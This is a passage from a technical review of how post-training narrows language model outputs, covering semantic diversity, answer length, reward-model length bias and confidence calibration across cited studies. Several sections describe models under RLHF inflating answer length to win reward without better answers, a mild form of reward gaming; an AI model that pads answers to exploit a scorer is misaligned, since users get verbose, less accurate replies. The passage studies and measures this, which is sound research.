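Each text becomes a vector of length one, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors. For such vectors the cosine distance is half the squared distance, and the average of that over independent pairs is the variance. Variance splits into a part within groups and a part between them, so, apart from sampling error,

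D_across = D_within + D_between

D_within, the per-input score, is the average distance between two answers to the same prompt. D_between measures how far apart the average answers to different prompts are. If answers to different prompts became more alike in meaning, D_between would fall.

Suppose D_within falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and D_across falls from 0.78 to 0.75. Then D_between rises from 0.38 to 0.55. Answers to different prompts look slightly more alike when pooled, but only because the answers to each prompt vary less.

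Kirk and colleagues found this pattern, with diversity falling much more among summaries of the same post than across posts. D_between must therefore have risen in their experiment. By this measure, RLHF made the summaries depend more on the posts.

That doesn't rule out a shared style. Summaries of different posts can open the same way and still differ greatly in meaning. The score based on word sequences might detect this, but it isn't split in the same way, so a fall in it could come from either part. A direct test would measure how well the post predicts one feature of the summary, such as its opening phrase or length, before and after RLHF.

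### Which training stage narrows answers most?

Kirk and colleagues did not report the diversity of the base model, so their comparison doesn't show how much SFT had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity through the whole training process in thirteen 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Their fifteen tasks included school mathematics, programming, news summaries, stories and questions about values, and they sampled sixteen answers to each prompt. The table shows the semantic diversity remaining after each stage as a share of the base model's, using the Sentence-BERT score averaged over all tasks.

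| Training line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT removed 62 points of diversity and DPO removed only 4. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38 points and DPO removed 23. DPO thus removed about a tenth of the diversity that remained after SFT in Think, and more than a third in Instruct. How much preference fine-tuning narrows a model seems to depend on how much diversity remains after earlier training.

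Karouzos and colleagues trace the difference to the SFT data. The Think data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The 38-point "loss" at this stage is therefore relative to the base model, and the second round of SFT widened the range of answers.

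The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 53 points of the base model's diversity on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, SFT removed 61 points and DPO only 2 more, so preference fine-tuning caused very little of this model's narrowing on the requests most like everyday use of an assistant. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and RLVR then removed 37.

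The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence for skipping both SFT and DPO than it looks, because most of these models also changed less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But after longer training on code, one of them solved 66.5% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, up from 1.6%, and its answers were on the whole as varied as the base model's.

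None of this shows whether answers to different prompts became more alike. Every score in the study compares answers to the same prompt and is then averaged over prompts, so the finding is within-input narrowing at each stage. The same samples would be enough to calculate D_across. D_within fell by 0.20, from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think, so D_across would have to fall by more than that to indicate flattening.

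### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity across all sixteen answers to a prompt, and then across only the correct ones if there were at least two.

On GSM8K, the base model's diversity score was 0.172 for all answers and 0.135 for correct ones. Think's scores were 0.051 and 0.050. Diversity fell by 0.121 overall and 0.085 among correct answers, so about 70% of the fall remains after removing the mistakes. On HumanEval, under 10% of the fall remains by the group's own figures, so nearly all the lost variety there consisted of programs that didn't work.

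These shares are rough. The same calculation for Think on MBPP gives about 65%, but the group reports 38%, so it may have calculated the share differently. The models are also compared on somewhat different problems, because a weak model tends to produce two correct answers only on the easier problems, while a strong one does so on hard problems too.

The loss of correct alternatives makes it less useful to draw several answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With sixteen answers, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to about 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was still far more accurate, so it had few errors left to correct, but sixteen near-copies also provide hardly more information than one answer.

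On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of several answers to the same question made nearly all the models slightly less accurate. When a model usually answers with the misconception, agreement among its answers is a poor guide to whether they are right.

### The format of the conversation

Base models usually receive plain text, while assistants usually receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Comparing them can therefore mix the effects of training and format.

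*Mysteries of mode collapse* contains an early hint that a prompt's format affects how varied the answers are. When janus presented the request for a random number as a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its choices fairly evenly, more so than davinci. When the same code appeared inside a chat, much of the bias returned. The model could still produce varied numbers after training, but it was much less likely to do so in a conversational format. Karouzos and colleagues also cite *The Price of Format* by Yun, An and colleagues (2025) for the finding that chat templates cause diversity collapse.

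To test another part of the format, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, and scored the final answers as before. On GSM8K, diversity stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing the format when the model is used can't undo it.

The paper's own scores for summaries fit this conclusion less well. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, the diversity of its summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and Daily Mail news articles, diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220.

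However, the quality fell sharply. A judge model preferred 98% of Think's news summaries to the reference summaries, but only half of those written without reasoning. Some of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries. These results suggest that the format matters on some tasks but not others, and that changing it to regain variety can lower quality.

### Shorter answers have less room to vary

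Differences in answer length make all of these comparisons harder. A long answer involves more choices than a short one, so it can vary more in total even if each choice is more predictable. Some scores have the opposite bias, because a long text repeats common words more often and so appears less varied.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat the length itself as part of what varies. Their main measure, canopy entropy, is

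CE = H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

where X is the prompt, N the length of the answer and Y its text. The first term on the right is uncertainty about when the answer will stop. The second is uncertainty about what it will contain, given its length. Dividing CE by the average length gives the average uncertainty per token.

One study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each task, it drew 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. The instruction-tuned version had lower uncertainty per token in all twelve comparisons, often by a lot, which agrees with the earlier work on narrowing.

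Total uncertainty over the whole answer did not always fall. For Gemma's stories, it rose by 29%, from 692 to 892 units, while average uncertainty per token fell from about 2.08 to 0.80. These figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. The total rose because the stories became longer, even though the tuned model had fewer plausible choices at each token. On coding, the same model's total fell by 97%, from 492 to 16. So whether fine-tuning has shrunk the range of possible answers depends on the task and on whether one measures uncertainty per token or per answer.

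Cheng and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and uncertainty per token among answers to the same prompt. In base models it was usually negative, meaning that longer answers tended to be more predictable. Fine-tuning raised the correlation in eleven of the twelve comparisons. For Qwen on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. It fell slightly for Llama on sentence completion. The researchers interpret the general pattern as a sign that fine-tuned models keep adding new information in their longer answers, whereas base models tend to ramble.

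In a statistical model of the results, the link between uncertainty per token and diversity of meaning was 2.9 times as strong after fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with what Karouzos and colleagues found in stories, where the diversity of word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The two findings can both be true because Karouzos and colleagues measured how much meaning varies on average, while Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly that variation rises and falls with uncertainty per token. Cheng and colleagues also found that tuned models' outputs vary less in meaning when uncertainty and length are held at their average values.

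This work corrects the claim that fine-tuning simply makes models less varied, but it doesn't test flattening either. Canopy entropy is conditional on the prompt, so it doesn't include I(X;Y). A model whose longer stories remain informative may still write a long story when the user asked for two lines. Because the work compares only the base and finished models, it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning. Base models also often treated the story prompts as text to continue, so part of the difference comes from their doing a different task.

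### Too narrow compared with what?

A fall in diversity relative to a base model is a fault only if the base model had the right amount. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people. It divides the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means its answers vary too much.

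Four small instruction-tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as if they were members of a given demographic group. Three of the models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth was close to the human level.

For programming problems, where two whole programs are rarely identical, the group measured how similar the code's structure was. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied code than the human programmers, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied code.

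Some of the extra variety in the Qwen result could be mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, whereas the human programs had all passed the tests for their problem. Karouzos and colleagues tried to remove the same difficulty.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio came within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The programming models also moved toward the human level, some from above and some from below. With small amounts of data, though, a model could move away from the human level. The one that started near it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before coming back down.

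They also prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that fits its SFT examples closely must therefore be about as diverse as they are. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where Think's answers were narrow after training on examples from two models, then widened after training on a broader set. The result is not direct evidence about preference fine-tuning, which the experiments did not include.

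A model can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still flatten the differences between groups. Suppose 70% of one group answers yes to a survey question and 70% of another group answers no. In each group, two randomly chosen people give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that answers yes 70% of the time for both groups has the same collision probability, so its ratio is 1, even though its answers don't depend on the group.

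### A shared style

People often complain that assistants all write in the same style, with headings, bullet points and a few stock phrases. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured how often 24 such features appeared in 1,000 outputs from each of thirteen models and in large collections of human text. On average, the models used headings about 169 times as often as the human text did, and the phrase "in conclusion" about 50 times as often. They used semicolons at 3% of the human rate.

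Much of this may be unrelated to post-training. A base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest rate of "delve into", about 178 times the human rate. Mahapatra's main explanation is that the models mostly produce formal, explanatory text, which contains more headings and lists than human writing as a whole. If so, part of the difference comes from comparing explanatory text with human writing of all kinds.

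Mahapatra goes further and concludes that alignment training, including RLHF, doesn't make the style worse. The evidence for this is weak, because the average overuse of the features rose in three of the four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models (by 138%, 174% and 1,194%) and fell in only one (by 14%). None of the changes was statistically significant, but with only 24 features of very different frequencies, the test could easily miss a real effect. The average is also very sensitive to single features. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-1B model, headings alone account for about 84% of it.

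None of the four pairs isolates preference fine-tuning, because each compares a base model with a finished one. The comparisons also don't show what kind of change took place. If every type of answer gained headings at the same rate, that would be a uniform shift. But OLMo-1B's tuned version put headings in nearly every output, so the presence of a heading can't depend much on the prompt. Whether this is flattening depends on how many of the prompts called for a structured document. Counting headings separately for requests that need them and requests that don't, such as a question about the capital of France, would answer this.

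## Does the length of an answer still follow what the question needs?

Length is the easiest of these behaviours to measure, because it only requires counting words. Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first in-depth study of the effect.

### How much of the reward comes from length?

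Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of paragraph-length answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one worse. For each dataset, they compared an SFT model with the same model after RLHF, which isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning.

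| Preference data | Average tokens before RLHF | Average tokens after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. They compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 between answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from the shift to longer answers.

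The 2% is a rough figure, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers averaged 120 tokens, so the lengths overlapped more, and the share rose to 15%. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before RLHF, so there was little reward to gain by writing more.

The last column of the table comes from a stranger experiment. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

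R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was the same for every question in a dataset, at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the SFT model. On WebGPT, they preferred the trained model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

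A reward like this ignores the question, since it is highest for a 156-token answer whether the question is about a capital or a vaccine. The KL penalty kept the model from reaching that length (its WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens), and Singhal and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't show whether lengths converged. But the win rates show that a model can do well in such comparisons without being rewarded for fitting its answer to the question. The usual way of measuring progress could therefore miss flattening, at least on data like WebGPT, where most questions call for a paragraph anyway.

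The rise from 100 to 230 tokens is evidence of a shift, but not yet of flattening.

### What reward models learn about length

The preference for longer answers in the data was fairly mild. The longer answer won 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, 60% of those from Stack and 63% of those from RLCD. The reward models' preference was much stronger. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72.

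To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training. On most comparisons, the predictions never became confident. Those that did usually favoured the longer answer, including when it was the wrong choice. Length seems to have been one of the few easily learned features, so a weak preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the scores. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found that scores rose with length across 4,000 answers from an SFT model.

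A reward model could generally score longer answers higher and still adjust its scores to the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* by replacing each prompt with a random one. The six reward models they tested still scored the same answer higher in over 85% of cases. This repeats the earlier finding from swapping prompts and has the same weakness, because both answers are off topic once the prompt is replaced.

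Their second test avoids the problem. The prompt stated a length limit, both answers addressed the question, and only one kept to the limit. The reward models chose that answer about half the time, no better than guessing. Length drove their scores, so they could evidently detect it, but the scores didn't reflect the limit stated in the prompt.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose steeply among short answers, levelled off among long ones, and in some cases eventually fell slightly. A length bonus of this shape can cause flattening even though it ignores the prompt, because it pushes short answers to grow more than long ones. Part of the curve may reflect quality rather than bias, though, since very short answers are often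 bad.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, preferred the correct answer less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

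### Long answers to short questions

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured the length of answers from finished assistants. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a short answer. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty inputs, such as "42" or a row of emoticons, where the model should ask what the person means. Another 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, such as the name of a capital. The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

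For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters its answer runs beyond that baseline, or zero if it is no longer. The overall index is the average of the model's median scores in the three categories. The team tested 76 models and model settings without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer can add) and counted only the final answer, not any separate reasoning.

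| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 172 | 596 | 823.5 | 531 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, has the best result. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was weak, at 0.21. Small scores don't mean much, because answering "The capital of France is Paris." instead of "Paris" already adds 26 characters. A median of 36 on factual questions is therefore little more than the effect of answering in a full sentence, whereas GLM-4.5's median of 985.5 is several paragraphs.

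Models also differ in where they write too much. GPT-5 answered factual questions almost as briefly as possible but wrote 272.5 extra characters in response to unclear inputs. GPT-4o was fairly brief on unclear inputs but wrote nearly 400 extra characters when the answer was a line of code. The excess in these models therefore depends on the type of input. Some of the excess on unclear inputs is debatable, because the right response to "42" is partly a matter of taste. GPT-5.2 replied with a sentence about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an offer to help with something else, which many people would find reasonable.

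YapBench can't show whether answer length still depends on what the question needs, because none of its prompts needs a long answer. It would record excess length whether fine-tuning lengthened all answers equally or made their length depend less on the question. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is helpful, which would help to distinguish these two cases.

The benchmark also includes no base models, so it can't confirm Borisov and colleagues' suggestion that post-training causes much of the excess length. The large differences between capable models do make that suggestion plausible.

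### Are longer answers better because they contain more?

One objection to calling all this a bias is that people often prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate. Borisov and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2024), who split an answer's advantage in comparisons into its general desirability and the amount of information it contains. Hu and colleagues found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information.

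The experiments with length as the reward support part of this objection. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons with the SFT model's ordinary answers. The model trained to reach a target length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The simulated judges must therefore have responded to something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

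But information that would improve one answer can be useless in another. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming, then described the contaminated dish, the work of Florey and Chain, wartime mass production and the Nobel Prize. These details would help explain how penicillin became a drug, but the user only needed a name. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and complex ones only for events that needed them. If so, how much information people prefer depends on the question, and a reward model that learns only "more is better" misses that dependence.

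Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

### A rough comparison before and after training

None of the studies discussed here measures how the slope of answer length against need changes during preference fine-tuning, but the averages in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate.

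Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, in their non-reasoning versions, against a reward model on prompts from real users. They then measured answer length on AlpacaEval, which contains general requests, and Arena-Hard-Auto, which contains harder ones. If the harder requests need longer answers on average, the difference in length between the two benchmarks is a crude measure of slope. The table also includes GR3, the group's own method for controlling length.

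| Model and training | AlpacaEval, tokens | Arena-Hard-Auto, tokens | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 737 | 1,139 | 402 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 1,993 | 2,374 | 381 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 859 | 1,377 | 518 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 778 | 1,171 | 393 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 1,670 | 2,343 | 673 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 765 | 1,178 | 413 | 1.54 |

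Ordinary training added 1,256 tokens to the 4B model's answers on AlpacaEval and 1,235 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a nearly uniform shift. The 8B model's answers to the difficult requests grew more than its other answers, so the difference in length widened. Neither model shows flattening when length is measured in tokens. But the ratio between the lengths fell in both models, and it fell substantially in the 4B model. If relative length matters more than the difference in tokens, the 4B model became less sensitive to the request.

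This is weak evidence because both benchmarks mix simple and complicated requests, so answer lengths could have become more uniform within each benchmark without changing the difference between the two. The models had also been post-trained before the experiment, so the "before" rows would already include any such effect from that training.

Fein and colleagues describe the reward model in this experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as overcorrected because of its results on school mathematics, but they also found that its scores rose with length on a broader set of prompts (correlation 0.27). Training against it in this experiment doubled the length of ordinary answers. The direction of a length bias can evidently depend on the kind of prompt, so a correction that works for one kind may worsen the bias on another.

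### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every extra token. This assumes that extra length is equally undesirable on every prompt. The penalty can offset a uniform increase in length, but it can't restore a lost connection between an answer's length and what the question needs. It is also hard to get right. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty during RLHF, training failed on two of their three data sets. On the third, the average answer fell from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated judges preferred the penalized model's answers only 44% of the time.

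Other methods remove the influence of length from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded some of the training comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, the new reward model chose correctly only 52.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues trained a small second model alongside the reward model to capture the preference for length, then discarded the second model. These methods treat length as a distraction from quality, which is wrong when a question needs a long answer.

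Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ALBM, computes

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

where q is a quality score trained to be unrelated to length, l is a score trained to follow length, and w is a weight that the model sets after reading the prompt x. A good w would be near zero for the capital of France and higher for the vaccine. Bu and colleagues compared ALBM on WebGPT with balanced data and with ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality but gives length no role in the final score.

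| Reward model | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors when the longer answer won | Overall accuracy | Average tokens after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 19% | 62.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 37% | 44% | 59.1% | 125 |
| ODIN | 39% | 45% | 57.9% | 206 |
| ALBM | 47% | 30% | 63.2% | 228 |

Balanced data and ODIN led to fewer mistakes when the shorter answer was better, but many more when the longer answer was better. ALBM lost less accuracy when the longer answer was better and was the most accurate overall. The model trained with ALBM beat the ordinary model in 37% of comparisons, lost in 28%, and tied in the rest.

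Bu and colleagues sorted the comparisons into two groups by which answer was longer, but they describe the groups as questions where length matters and questions where it doesn't. A long answer may have won for some other reason, such as being correct. A more relevant analysis looked at four categories of questions, including cooking and legal advice, in which the link between length and human ratings varied in strength. ALBM's reliance on length followed this variation more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did. This suggests that w reflects a real property of the prompt, although four categories aren't many. Bu and colleagues don't report whether the language model trained with ALBM varied the length of its answers accordingly.

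GR3, the method in the earlier table, doesn't need to estimate how long an answer should be. For each prompt it draws a group of answers and multiplies each one's reward R by a factor that falls with length:

R̂ = R / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length of the group, and α is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%, whether the average is 10 words or 400. A prompt whose answers are all long therefore gets no extra penalty. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by this factor because subtracting a penalty lets a model earn reward by being brief even when the answer is bad.

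On Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary training raised the 8B model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so most of the added length was unnecessary for the higher score. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the 4B model's score from 40.1 to 33.9 and nearly tripled the length of its answers, while GR3 raised the score from 40.1 to 44.1.

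In principle, GR3 could also make length more sensitive to the question. Shortening an answer about a capital city doesn't make it worse, so the shorter versions should score higher. Cutting an explanation of vaccines should lower R and cancel the benefit of being shorter. This depends on the reward model giving lower scores to answers that omit something important. The average lengths are consistent with this account, since the difference between the two benchmarks grew slightly in the 8B model and by 116 tokens in the 4B model, but Li and colleagues didn't measure length prompt by prompt.

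### When the prompt states the length

Some prompts state how long the answer should be, so the length they need is clear. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested whether models follow such limits by adding a maximum word count to about 800 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models of the time had given to the original prompt. The table compares the average answer length with and without the limit.

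| Model | No limit stated, words | Limit stated, words | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B after SFT and DPO | 211 | 216 | 65.8% |
| The same, with a length penalty in DPO | 187 | 178 | 45.0% |
| The same, trained on length instructions | 220 | 151 | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 296 | 162 | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 145 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 49.3% |

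Stating a length limit had no visible effect on the average length of the first model's answers. The length penalty made answers shorter with or without a limit, but barely changed how the model responded to the instruction. After training on length instructions, the model's answers became much shorter when the prompt gave a limit and slightly longer when it didn't.

That training uses ordinary preference pairs. If the preferred answer is 200 words long and the rejected one 100, the researchers add a limit of, say, 150 words to the prompt and swap the labels. They also include a version with a limit that both answers meet, and keep the original labels. The ranking of the same two answers then depends on the limit, so the model can't do well by always favouring the longer one.

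The Llama 2 base model already exceeded the limit in 62.6% of cases, so these results don't show that preference fine-tuning made models ignore length limits. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on far more data, cut its answers almost in half when the prompt stated a limit. Full post-training therefore appears to have made the model more sensitive to length limits, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the preference stage from that of SFT.

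Cai and colleagues found that swapping the labels soon taught their reward models to check the length limit, but made them worse at judging which answer was better. The researchers therefore kept the answer fixed and varied the prompt instead. The reward model learns to score a good answer higher under its original prompt than under one with a length limit that the answer breaks, and to score a rejected answer higher under a prompt with a limit that it meets than under the original.

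This response-conditioned training directly targets rewards that ignore the prompt. If the score depends only on the answer, so that r(x, y) = g(y), the two scores being compared are identical, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of one half. A preference for length, or for any other feature of the answer alone, therefore doesn't help in this comparison. The training needs both kinds of example. With only the first kind, a reward model can give lower scores to any prompt that contains a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy on length instructions fell to chance or below.

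Cai and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of the six reward models from 54–61% to 70–73% on pairs where the better answer was not systematically the longer one. A small Qwen2 model trained with RLHF against one of these reward models gave answers about half as long as when it was trained against the ordinary reward model (277 instead of 597), and it won 49% of comparisons with the starting model instead of 40%. But the training examples all specify a length, which people rarely do when they ask a simple question such as what the capital of France is. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether their models had also learned to infer the right length from the question.

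## Does a model lose track of when it is likely to be wrong?

A model's confidence, like the length of its answers, should vary with the question, because it is more likely to be right on some questions than others. A model that always gets the capital of France right, but gets obscure drug doses right only half the time, should be more confident about the capital. If training makes it equally confident about both, its confidence has become less sensitive to the question.

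Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, they can look at the probability the model gives each option. They can ask an open question repeatedly and count how often the most common answer comes up. They can also ask the model to state a percentage or choose a phrase such as "almost certain", or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the numbers computed inside the model. Training can damage one of these signals and leave another intact, and users normally see only the assistant's text.

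### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

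Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, getting 60% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right.

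| Confidence on hard questions | Confidence on easy questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row the model is badly overconfident, but its confidence is still higher when it is more likely to be right. Anyone who knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level can correct for this by reading 0.95 as 0.6 and 0.99 as 0.9. This correction is impossible in the third row, because this measure of confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE is almost the same for these two rows, and it is perfect for the last row, where confidence never varies.

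Discrimination is therefore the better test for flattening, although the choice of scale matters here too. From the first row to the second, the odds rise almost uniformly, by a factor of 12.7 for hard questions and 11 for easy ones. But the gap in percentage points shrinks from 30 to 4, and a person who reads "95%" and "99%" would probably treat both answers as safe.

### Early evidence from RLHF models

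OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's calibration was worse after RLHF than before. Few developers have published similar measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

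A calibration plot shows how accurate a model is at each level of confidence. If accuracy still rises with confidence after RLHF, then confidence still carries some information about which answers are correct. But the curve alone doesn't show how many answers fall at each level, so it can't show how well the model separates correct answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4 result therefore shows that the model's confidence was distorted after RLHF, but not whether some of that information was also lost.

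An earlier experiment suggested that much of the damage was distortion. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that an RLHF model looked very poorly calibrated, but that changing its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options, so a value above 1 makes probabilities less extreme. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.95 into 0.76. Changing the temperature can't separate two questions if the model gives both of its answers a probability of 0.99, so it would not have fixed the calibration if RLHF had made the model equally confident about everything.

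Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix. They also didn't compare how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones before and after RLHF, so the model may have lost some of that ability even where calibration recovered.

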